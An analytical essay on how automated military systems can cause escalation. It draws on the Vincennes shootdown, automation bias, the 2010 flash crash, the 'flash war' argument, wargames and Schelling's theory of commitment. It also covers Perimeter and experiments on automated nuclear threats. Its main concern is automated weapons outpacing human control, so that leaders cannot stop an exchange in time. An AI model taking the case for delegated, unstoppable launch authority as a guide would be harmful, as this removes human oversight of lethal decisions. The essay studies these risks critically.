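On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised air-defence system, and accounts differ on how much it was to blame. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, attributes the misidentification to Aegis. The US Navy's investigators, who are the better source because they had access to the ship's records, blamed the crew's reading of the Aegis data, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew believed it was diving towards them at the speed of a fighter. The investigators suspected that "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" had played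 a major role. The captain ordered the launch himself, so nothing stopped it.

The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. They were already fighting Iranian patrol boats, and Iran had recently moved three F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the airport Flight 655 took off from. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that American intelligence thought, without direct evidence, that Iran might have adapted its F-14s to attack ships. The political scientist Robert Jervis had written that people "perceive what they expect to be present", as quoted on the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki.

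How an automated system identifies an aircraft depends partly on the starting probabilities it is given. Suppose an airliner is 20 times as likely as a fighter to produce a particular radar track. If only one aircraft in 100 in the area is a fighter, the chance that this one is a fighter is about 1 in 2,000. If an intelligence report leads A's programmers to raise the starting probability of a fighter to 90 percent, the same track leaves a 31 percent chance. Raising it in a crisis is reasonable, but it also makes the system more likely to mistake an airliner for a target when such a mistake is most dangerous.

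American Patriot missile batteries made a different kind of mistake in 2003, when they shot down several friendly aircraft. Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that there were people in the loop. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (written after November 2024) attributes the shootdowns to false confidence in the system's identification of friend and foe. The system misidentified the aircraft, and the people who should have refused to approve the firing trusted it.

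*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's judgement when one's own would be better. The same article describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which participants who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at a monitoring task than those without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. According to The Forge, this is partly because automation turns people from operators into observers, and people are poor at noticing rare errors when they aren't in control.

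A's officers need some way to tell when the software is wrong, which usually means information that didn't pass through it. Petrov and the NORAD staff could check their warnings against radar. A colonel whose screen displays only "attack by B, recommended reply 12 drones" has nothing to compare it with. Telling officers to distrust the software wouldn't solve the problem, because although Patriot operators should have trusted their system less, the *Vincennes* crew would have done better to believe the altitude and speed on their displays.

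### An accident, seen from the other side

If B is the only enemy on the list in A's system, the system will probably attribute the destruction of A's watchtower to B, even if smugglers, insurgents or a third state did it. A third party might even want the system to make this mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that adversaries or third parties might hack early-warning algorithms or feed them false signals, and a border system could be vulnerable to the same interference.

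Even when the system correctly blames B, the strike may have been an accident. After the *Vincennes* incident, Iran accused the United States of shooting down the airliner on purpose. Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to fight America, The Forge reports. The investigators rejected Iran's charge, and Washington apologised and offered compensation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Iranians could not see the confusion aboard the ship. They could see that one of the world's most advanced air-defence ships had destroyed an airliner on a scheduled flight, which made a mistake seem unlikely.

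B's system would have even less information. A missile fired by mistake leaves the same radar track and crater as one fired on purpose. The evidence of a mistake is in A's software logs and the reaction of A's officers, which B's sensors can't observe. A could send a message saying the strike was an error, but a deliberate attacker could send the same message to delay B's response. Unless B's designers have given their system a category for accidents and some way to verify them, it will treat the strike as an attack and respond to it.

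### Fear or ambition

Even if A's system correctly determines that B struck the watchtower on purpose, B's motive is still unknown. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted two explanations of how states misjudge each other and end up at war. In the *spiral model*, both states mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression and responds with threats, which the other takes as proof of hostility. In the *deterrence model*, one state wants to expand, and it attacks because its opponents' restraint has convinced it that they won't fight. Study notes on adambrown.info associate the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second.

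According to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, in both models a state adopts a policy because it wrongly expects the other side to give way. But the models call for opposite remedies, since firmness may stop an ambitious state and alarm a frightened one. The standing instruction to answer every attack fixes the choice in advance, because it is based on the deterrence model's assumption that every unanswered strike invites another.

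Two states can also threaten each other without misreading anything. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the *security dilemma* as the situation in which policies that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. For example, B may fully accept that A's government wants a quiet border, but A's 1,000 drones can destroy B's radars as well as stop an incursion, and A's next government may have other aims. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare therefore uses "spiral" only for conflicts fed by misperception and treats conflicts that come from competition for security separately.

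Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. He called the absence of both conditions "doubly dangerous". Writing about the United States and China in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) thinks autonomous weapons do poorly on both. The two countries develop them in secret, which hides whether they are for attack or defence, and the side that moves first may gain an advantage.

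To tell fear from ambition, A's system would need information about what B would do if A stopped. The fighting won't provide it, because a frightened B and an ambitious B would both answer every strike. If A's system starts by assigning the two equal probability, it will still do so after a hundred rounds.

A could learn more about B's motives by leaving a strike unanswered. Suppose that a frightened B would attack again during only 10 percent of such pauses, by mistake, and an ambitious B during 80 percent. If B holds fire, the probability that it is frightened rises from 50 to 82 percent, and after a second quiet pause it reaches 95 percent. If B attacks during the first pause, the probability that it is ambitious rises to 89 percent. A would have to accept some damage, and an ambitious government that expected the test could hold fire for two rounds while it brought up more drones. Even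 so, A would learn more from two pauses than from a hundred exchanges. Its instruction to answer every attack prevents it from pausing.

Diplomats can also ask whether B is calling up reservists, what it wants in the dispute and whether its leaders have made promises at home that they can't easily take back. They often reach the wrong conclusion, but a border system built around cameras and radar doesn't detect most of this evidence.

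### Gestures that don't register

States in a crisis often communicate through their actions. As Sacks explains, a signal works only if the other side receives it and understands what the sender meant. Leaders often misunderstand signals, but he reports that autonomous systems in recent wargames understood them less well than people did.

Suppose an officer in B sends five drones to hit an empty field beside one of A's barracks. An experienced officer in A may understand that B could have hit the barracks and chose not to. A's classifier, if nobody has prepared it for this, will probably record an attack that did little damage or a failed attack on the barracks. The reply will be small if it depends on the damage, but if it depends on the presumed target, A's system may bomb a barracks in B, which is the kind of strike B had avoided.

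A pause is even harder to recognise because nothing happens in it. A program that acts only when it detects an attack will do nothing during six quiet hours. A program that also tracks how long the quiet has lasted can't easily tell whether B is offering to stop or reloading.

An aircraft that turns back after a warning leaves ambiguous evidence. On 2 July 1988, the day before the *Vincennes* incident, the American cruiser *Halsey* sent radio warnings to two Iranian aircraft near the Strait of Hormuz, and they turned away. People could conclude that the pilots had heeded the warnings. Software that counted hostile approaches might record two more and raise its estimate of the threat for the following day.

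A's designers could train their system to recognise such gestures, which would probably help. But people often invent signals for the occasion, so the receiver has to work out what a new one means. And if a particular gesture reliably prevented a reply, an attacker could use it to buy time.

### Could machines do better?

Tired, angry or badly trained people also make fatal mistakes in most wars, and stress contributed to the *Vincennes* disaster. Software doesn't tire or panic, and it can check an alarm against every other sensor in a fraction of a second. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI might improve early warning for such reasons, and that recognising a launch sooner would give leaders longer to think. Its argument also allows that operators might trust AI too little and, after a few failures, ignore a good system that could have exposed a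 false alarm.

According to the article, militaries are unlikely to fully automate early warning because they test their systems strictly and want to keep control of their most destructive weapons. States that are confident their nuclear forces would survive an attack should have the least reason to take risks with AI. But by the article's own account, there isn't enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI affects nuclear stability.

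Messmer agrees that AI could buy time, but she thinks nuclear crises have all the features that AI handles badly. They are rare, each depends on the history of the states involved, and peacetime data may be misleading. Designers of early-warning software would have to rely on simulated attacks because there is no large collection of real ones to learn from.

A border system would be easier to train in one respect, because the border produces harmless events every day. With a few years of recordings, software could probably learn to recognise hunters and stray drones very well, which would remove many of the 73 false alarms. But real attacks by B would still be rare, B could change its tactics, and the recordings would contain very little about B's intentions.

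The rate of errors matters because each false alarm gives the system another chance to start an exchange. The Forge is therefore only partly right to object that it is the wrong measure. The Forge argues that the most dangerous errors are the serious ones that human supervisors don't notice, and this objection is stronger once an exchange has begun. If A's system strikes by mistake and B's system answers, the answer is a real attack, and the best sensors will report it accurately. Better sensing can then help only by giving someone more time to work out how the exchange began, and a system built to reply within ten minutes may use the extra time to reply sooner.

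## When the exchange is faster than the people in charge

Suppose A's government wants to stop its border system. A duty officer needs 25 minutes to work out that the night's explosions are all part of one exchange. Getting the ministers onto a secure line takes an hour, they argue for 20 minutes, and their order takes another 15 to reach the command post. In those two hours, the two systems make 12 replies between them, one every ten minutes. If each system has a multiplier of 1.2, the 12th reply is about 9 times the size of the first strike, or 45 drones instead of five.

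The ministers would also be working from old information. A briefing written half an hour into the exchange would describe a strike by nine drones. By the time the ministers began to discuss it, the latest strike would have involved 21.

If each strike is m times the size of the last, each reply takes time t, and leaders need time D to intervene, the strikes grow by a factor of m^(D/t) before leaders can stop them. Because the delay is in the exponent, shortening it greatly limits this growth. A government that got its order through in one hour instead of two would face strikes 3 times the size of the first, instead of 9 times.

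Two hours is only a guess, and people can be much quicker. In 1979, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no Soviet attack was under way, but its staff were already on duty and had one well-rehearsed question to answer.

A colonel at the command post could press the abort button long before the ministers met. He might see no reason to, since each recommendation on his screen answers a real attack with force that seems roughly proportionate. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, points out that commanders can keep their formal authority while algorithms determine which information they see and which options look feasible in the time available. The colonel may also be short of time. If the border has 20 sectors and he has to approve a reply in each of them every ten minutes, he has 30 seconds per reply. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in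 *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, warn that human control is already shrinking to pressing a "go" button.

### The flash-war argument

People who fear that automated forces could escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene call this a "flash war", after the 2010 "flash crash" in American financial markets. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, and the German researchers Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer did much to develop the argument in the 2010s. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, a later version of the argument, was written by an American battalion commander, a doctoral student in mathematics and a former bond trader.

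They argue that moves which look rational one at a time can add up to a disaster. Each investor who sells in a falling market may be acting sensibly, but together they speed up the fall. Likewise, a military system whose goal is to win may select escalation as the best immediate move. Its designers would find the result hard to predict because it also depends on the enemy's software. A can test its border system against a copy of itself or a guess at B's system, but B won't give A access to the real one. If the exchange runs faster than people can follow, having an officer approve each step may delay the escalation without preventing it.

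Two governments that want a quiet border could still build such quick systems, because each has a reason to keep up with the other's speed. Suppose that both systems start with ten-minute replies and A's engineers cut theirs to five. A's drones can now hit B's while B's are still on the ground, so B cuts its reply time to five minutes as well. Neither side has gained an advantage, but up to 24 replies now fit into the two-hour delay instead of 12. If each side starts with 1,000 drones, B would run short at the 23rd reply, five minutes before the ministers' order to stop arrived.

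Both governments would be better off if both systems were slow, but each is better off with a faster system whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to stay slow would be hard to verify because reply time is a software setting that engineers could change overnight.

In some fields, defenders have little choice but to automate their response. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, gives the example of cyber and electronic warfare, where attacking programs act at machine speed and a defence that waited for human approval would come too late. The foundation also expects the side with the faster decision cycle to have an overwhelming advantage in future wars generally, but this claim is probably too strong for most kinds of fighting.

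### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in an already volatile market, an American mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. The company used a program that started selling at 2:32 p.m. and aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes this account from a joint report by the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

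High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the contracts at first, but they avoid large holdings. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of all the market's intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The computers therefore resold what they had bought, often to each other, which regulators called a "hot potato" effect (quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*). In one 14-second stretch, contracts changed hands 27,000 times for a net purchase of about 200, according to the official summary copied in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The fund's program tied its selling to trading volume, so every 1,000 contracts the other programs traded among themselves raised its selling target by 90.

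By 2:45:28 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), then chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange where E-minis trade, told Congress in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* that the price had just fallen by 12.75 points, or more than 1 percent, in about half a second. *Stop orders*, standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level, caused part of the fall. One for 150 contracts pushed the price from 1062 to 1058.25, which triggered another for 150 contracts that pushed it to 1056.

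The exchange's software then halted trading for five seconds, as it does automatically when stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six points. During the halt, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades went through. When trading resumed, the price held steady, and over the next three minutes it rose by more than 40 points. According to FOW, the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, after the recovery had begun.

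Duffy credited the halt, which his company had an interest in defending. Regulators also reported that prices stabilised as trading resumed. Shares offer a rough comparison because the stock exchanges had no equivalent halt. They did have a market-wide halt, but at that time of day it required a fall of 20 percent, and the Dow Jones index had fallen by just under 10 percent. Many individual shares kept falling for minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. Most prices had returned to normal by 3:08.

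Retellings sometimes exaggerate how fast the market fell. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law says the Dow fell over 9 percent in five minutes, but that is close to its loss for the whole day up to that point. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that the sudden part of the decline was more than 5 percent within a few minutes.

The Center also calls high-frequency trading the primary driver of the crash. But Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three days before it and found that the most active high-frequency traders hadn't changed their trading pattern as prices fell. Their programs apparently behaved as usual in a market that could not absorb so large a sale. A's or B's command system could likewise pass every peacetime test and still contribute to a runaway exchange when it interacted with the other side's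 system.

### No exchange to halt the war

All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, which could halt trading for everyone at once, whether or not they wanted to stop. No one could do the same to A's and B's systems. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law concedes that its analogy is weak here, because combat lacks the central control that a trading halt requires.

Share trading is a closer parallel to two independent states because it was spread across several competing venues. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in its own market that afternoon, orders went to electronic venues with fewer buyers, which made some shares fall further, according to Duffy. A pause by A's system alone might likewise fail to stop an exchange of strikes if B's system kept striking, though A would at least have stopped adding to it.

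Stock exchanges could also undo much of the flash crash's damage by cancelling nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. If A or B hit a barracks by mistake, it could pay compensation but could not undo the deaths.

A falling price also attracts buyers, because anyone who thinks a contract is worth 1,100 points has a reason to buy it at 1,056. The five-second halt gave such buyers time to place their orders. On a border, larger strikes don't make a program that must answer each one any more likely to stop. After a five-second pause, A's and B's systems would most likely resume where they left off, so a pause there would have to last long enough for the ministers to meet.

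### Wargames with people in command

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND used a wargame to explore how AI and autonomous weapons might affect a conventional conflict. Human players represented China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other, in a future East Asia where all of them had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published an account of the moves.

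Early in the game, Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands to show that they could defend them, and set the missile defences on their warships to fully autonomous. RAND reports that players chose different autonomy settings to signal resolve. This time China only watched the exercise, then followed its AI's advice to blockade one Japanese port with one destroyer. The Americans saw no point in the blockade and didn't know how to interpret it.

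After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The two countries responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets and declared victory when the fleets withdrew out of range. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if play had continued.

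RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation instead emphasises that the two sides misread each other over the blockade and the submarine campaign, and that attacking unmanned craft seemed like a small step because nobody died. Blockades and submarine hunts also take far longer than a computer's decisions. The game therefore supports the worries about misreading more strongly than it supports the claim about speed, and a different group of players might have produced a different outcome.

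RAND also judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can hold back and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. It judged the reverse, with machines deciding and people fighting, the most dangerous, and China's arrangement in the game was closer to that. But Japan and the United States left the initiative to China by being cautious. A and B have machines making the decisions and doing most of the fighting, so the pressure to retaliate may stay low until a drone hits an occupied barracks.

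*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that nobody had tested the idea of flash wars, which had appeared only in literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games. In 2023 CSIS ran two crisis exercises with 29 players who each had at least ten years of experience in national security. It randomly split them into two groups and told only one how far a fictional nuclear rival had adopted AI. The rival's moves followed a script that escalated each round. In the opening crisis, CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups' choices. Most players in both groups combined military measures with diplomacy or other measures and looked for ways to calm the situation.

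The result counts against the idea that a rival's AI makes experienced people reckless. It provides little evidence about speed, because the exercises varied what the players knew and not how fast events moved. With only 29 players, the exercises could also have missed a moderate effect. CSIS thinks senior leaders are unlikely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. That may well be right, but A's and B's governments handed over only decisions about the border, and did so before there was a crisis.

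### Weapons still take time to arrive

The main objection to the flash-war argument is that software can't make a drone fly faster or a crew reload sooner. Movement and supply set the pace of most fighting, so a computer that decides in a thousandth of a second still has to wait for forces to move and resupply.

Suppose A and B each need nine minutes to prepare a drone and fly it to its target, the exchange starts with five drones, and both multipliers are 1.2. The table shows how large the strikes become in the two hours before the ministers' order arrives.

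| Time to decide | Time per reply | Replies in two hours | Drones in the last reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | About 9 minutes | 13 | 53 |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 12 | 45 |
| 6 minutes | 15 minutes | 8 | 21 |
| 21 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 | 10 |
| 51 minutes | 1 hour | 2 | 7 |

Cutting the decision time from one minute to one second adds only eight drones to the last reply, while cutting it from 51 minutes to one minute adds 38. The objection is therefore right that a race for faster computers gains A and B very little once the drones' flight takes up most of each cycle. But the exchange can move too fast for the ministers even without such computers, if A and B stop holding a long discussion before each reply. An officer who took six minutes over each decision would cut the last strike by more than half, even if he approved every recommendation.

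Decision speed matters more where the weapon acts almost at once or the target must respond within seconds. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation classifies cyber defence, jamming, missile defence and the active protection systems on vehicles as machine-speed systems. It puts loitering weapons and drone swarms in a slower group that leaves time for a person to take part, and expects that group to become the most common on future battlefields. Drones fighting each other at close range are probably an exception. By this classification, A and B could keep people in the loop for most strikes on the ground, and would mainly need full automation to shoot down incoming drones.

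Fast defensive systems are usually less dangerous than their speed suggests. An interceptor that destroys an incoming drone ends that attack without doing new damage that the other side might retaliate for, unless it hits an airliner or a friendly aircraft by mistake. Cyber attacks are more worrying. A's software might disable B's radars within seconds to protect A's drones, but B might also use those radars to watch for nuclear missiles. B's leaders could then spend the next hour wondering whether A had blinded them to prepare for a first strike. CSIS similarly warns that attacks on a rival's networks could blind it and set off an automatic retaliation system like the Soviet "dead hand".

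Nuclear weapons give a state little reason to decide faster than their flight time requires. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, however fast the attacker's computers are. Neighbours like A and B would have much less warning. Still, a state whose submarines or mobile launchers would survive an attack can wait for it to land before replying, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 show the value of checking another sensor first. A state that expects to lose its weapons on the ground is more tempted to act quickly.

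The steps from a wrecked watchtower to a nuclear threat therefore take very different amounts of time. A's and B's systems could classify an attack and choose a reply in seconds, while the drones would take minutes to arrive and hours to run out. Longer-range missiles might reach their targets quickly, but crews would need time to reload the launchers. Bringing up troops for a large conventional war would take days or weeks, giving leaders who had missed the first two hours many chances to intervene. But nuclear forces can start to go on alert within minutes, as American bomber crews did in 1980.

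A nuclear threat is only a message, so sending it takes almost no time. Deciding to send it would normally be slow, because a head of government would want to consult advisers and consider how the enemy might respond. A government could remove that delay by writing the threat in advance and authorising its system to send it.

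## Why automated nuclear threats are both credible and dangerous

Before A's government can write a nuclear threat into its system, it has to decide what should trigger the threat. One obvious trigger is the approaching loss of something vital, such as the army on the border or the nearest large city. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites a New York Times report that US intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. Such red lines are often vague or secret, so one side's drones could cross a red line set by the other side that isn't in the first side's software.

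Conventional strikes can also hit nuclear forces directly, or the radars and radio links they depend on. The American political scientist Barry Posen made this argument about NATO and the Soviet Union in the 1980s. An attacker who wants only to win the conventional battle may wear down the enemy's nuclear forces along the way, and the enemy can't tell that this was unintended. Suppose B keeps 30 mobile nuclear launchers at bases that also house its conventional missiles, and its generals think they need 10 to be sure of retaliating. A's system attacks the conventional missiles and happens to destroy two nuclear launchers an hour, though its logs list only attacks on conventional missile bases. After ten hours B has 10 launchers left, and its leaders have to use them, threaten to use them, or risk losing them.

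Some states might not wait that long. Russia's 2020 doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were attacking Russia or its allies. A 2024 amendment added a massive launch of "air and space attack means", which covers more than ballistic missiles. Podvig cautions that Russia may have published such wording to keep attackers guessing, and that the wording doesn't make an early launch the preferred option. But if B programmed a similar rule into its system, 300 of A's drones taking off after a false alarm might trigger the rule.

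A government might also make a nuclear threat to halt the other side. If B has run out of drones while A's are still coming, B has few other ways to make A stop. Such a threat would be compellence, which scholars generally consider harder than deterrence. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that complying means visibly giving in, and that people usually try harder to keep what they have than others try to change it.

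### The trouble with threatening suicide

Suppose B threatens to destroy one of A's cities unless A's drones stop by dawn, and A has nuclear missiles on submarines that would survive any attack. If the drones are still flying at dawn, B can carry out its threat and probably lose its own cities, or do nothing and lose face. A's ministers can see that doing nothing would be better for B, so they have good reason to ignore the threat.

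Political scientists disagree about how often nuclear threats work. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise statistics and case studies by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. Sceptics also point to the Kargil War of 1999. Pakistan put troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the new situation, but this failed. Others think a state can make nuclear threats believable if it uses the right methods.

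The American economist Thomas Schelling (1980), whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* first appeared in 1960, described two of the main ways to make a threat credible. A state can give up its own freedom to back down, or it can create a risk of war that it doesn't fully control.

Schelling uses a house sale to show how a buyer can gain credibility by making one of his own options worse. The buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows this and holds out for more. The buyer then makes a binding bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so once the seller has seen the bet, the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

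### Chicken between machines

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The same game can describe a nuclear crisis. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, a state gains 10 points if it stands firm and the other backs down, and loses 10 if it backs down alone. If both stand firm, they fight a nuclear war and each loses 1,000.

| | B backs down | B stands firm |
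|---|---|---|
| A backs down | A 0, B 0 | A −10, B +10 |
| A stands firm | A +10, B −10 | A −1,000, B −1,000 |

With these numbers, A should stand firm only if it is more than 99 percent sure that B will back down. B is in the same position, so neither has much reason to believe the other's promises to stand firm.

If a driver throws his steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver, both know he can no longer swerve. A could similarly announce that its system will launch a nuclear missile if B's drones are still flying at dawn, and that nobody in A can stop it. B would then have to choose between losing 10 and losing 1,000. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, thinks a computer solves the credibility problem because it is "untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal."

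The threat can work even if B is unsure that the machine exists. If B thinks A would back down without the machine, B should still give way when it puts the chance that the machine is real above 1 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz also argue that an uncertain claim could be enough. But a threat that works at such low odds makes bluffing very easy, and B's experts know this. A might therefore have to demonstrate the system, which gives it a reason to build a real one.

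The advantage disappears if B does the same. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. Whoever says them first wins a face-to-face negotiation, but two people bargaining by letter may each sign a binding offer before the other's arrives and end up bound to incompatible positions. Two governments could make the same mistake in one night. A's minister activates a system that will launch unless B's drones stop, and B's minister, who hasn't yet heard, activates one that will launch unless A's drones stop. Either choice would have won the game if the other side had known about it in time. Instead, neither minister has a decision left to make at dawn, and each side loses 1,000 points.

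A secret commitment is worse than none, because it can't influence the other side but still removes the option of backing down. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union makes this mistake. It has built a doomsday machine that will automatically destroy life on Earth after a nuclear attack, but hasn't announced it when an American general sends his bombers to attack the country.

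Real crises usually give both sides more than one chance to back down. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) therefore treats the Cuban missile crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time, in which the two sides may collide before either gives way.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

If someone in a rowing boat says, "Row, or I'll tip us both out," nobody will believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, the threat becomes much more convincing, because the boat might now tip even if he doesn't want it to. This is Schelling's example of a "threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener doesn't have to prove that he would choose disaster, since the outcome is partly out of his hands. Schelling compares the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, where a person may slip while trying not to.

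By the same reasoning, a small war frightens both sides partly because it might become a big one if someone panics or mistakes an accident for an attack. Schelling notes that such a threat may exist whether or not anyone realises it. A and B have therefore been threatening each other with nuclear war since the first reply, though neither government has mentioned nuclear weapons.

Suppose each round of the exchange carries a 2 percent risk of nuclear war. The chance of getting through one round safely is 0.98, so the risk over n rounds is

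1 − 0.98ⁿ

If the risk stays at 2 percent in every round, the cumulative risk is 18 percent after 10 rounds, 33 percent after 20, and just over 50 percent after 35. If the risk per round starts at 2 percent and grows by 20 percent each round, as the strikes do when each reply is 1.2 times the last attack, the cumulative risk reaches 56 percent after only 12 rounds. That many rounds fit into the two hours A's ministers need to intervene.

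Schelling thought that such a risk could put pressure on the other side if it had time to comply before the risk accumulated. At his illustrative rate of 1 percent a week, the cumulative risk would take 40 weeks to reach 33 percent. At 2 percent every ten minutes, A and B would reach that level in three hours and twenty minutes, perhaps before either cabinet had agreed on what the other wanted.

Past luck may also mislead officials. As Schelling remarks, surviving one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette is no reason to think the game is safe. If A and B got through 20 rounds unharmed, their officials might conclude that the danger had been slight, but even with a 2 percent risk of nuclear war in each round, about two-thirds of such exchanges would end without one.

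Schelling also gives an argument for automating the risk. He imagines a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. The owner can't stop it, but it stops when the other side complies. He suggests that a more automatic box might be less dangerous, because the enemy would have less reason to prolong the crisis to see whether the owner loses his nerve. This seems right for a single box that both sides understand. If B sets up a second box with the same odds, each box keeps spinning until the other side gives in, and the risk of war over 20 rounds rises from 33 to 55 percent.

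### What Perimeter did

The Soviet Union came closest to building a doomsday machine in the 1980s with Perimeter, its system for retaliating even if the leadership died. Western writers often call it Dead Hand.

According to Podvig, the process began when the leaders, warned of an attack, issued a preliminary command. This made a launch possible and authorised a reserve command post to order one. The post could do so only if nuclear explosions were confirmed on Soviet territory and it established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Schwartz and Horowitz report that the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for explosions, and then checked whether the link to the leaders still worked. If the post ordered a launch, special command missiles could send the order to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between. Podvig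 uses the name Perimeter only for this communication system.

Accounts differ on what the people in the reserve post had to do. In Wired magazine's 2009 account, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarises it, the decision fell to one man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. The journalist David Hoffman called the system "ultrafast and automated" once the leaders had given the order. Podvig writes that nobody outside knows how much freedom the operators had. Soviet documents show that officials discussed a fully automatic mode, to be switched on in a period of danger after notifying the enemy, but the leadership didn't support the idea enough and the system never ran that way. Podvig's account is probably the most reliable because he works from documents. In his account, someone would still have had to judge the situation before a launch.

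IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* repeats Wired's claim that Perimeter came online in 1985, while other writers say the late 1980s. The article also reports that the system had been an open secret only since 1993. Until then, Perimeter could hardly have deterred an enemy who hadn't heard of it. It may still have reassured leaders in Moscow, who had less need to launch on an ambiguous warning if they were confident that their country would retaliate after their deaths. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that the system still works and that Russia has improved it.

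Perimeter was designed to react to nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which are hard to confuse with a border incident. A state that threatened to launch automatically if drones were still flying at dawn would be setting a much lower threshold, and would be using automation to win a dispute rather than to retaliate after its capital was destroyed.

### Asking members of parliament

Nobody has observed a state making an automated nuclear threat to win a dispute, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested such threats with survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, people control the launch. In the other, Putin announces that AI will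 launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm the threat in both versions.

The experiments used two samples of the British public and one of members of parliament (MPs).

| Sample | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people readier to back down? | Did it make an accident seem more likely? |
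|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes; strong opposition to crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No, about 39 percent either way | Yes; support for crossing the line fell by about 9 points | No clear difference |

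Participants in the first sample read that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz left this statement out for the later two samples because they thought a real system might include an override and wanted a harder test. The omission may explain why the second sample showed no clear change in readiness to back down, though chance could also explain it.

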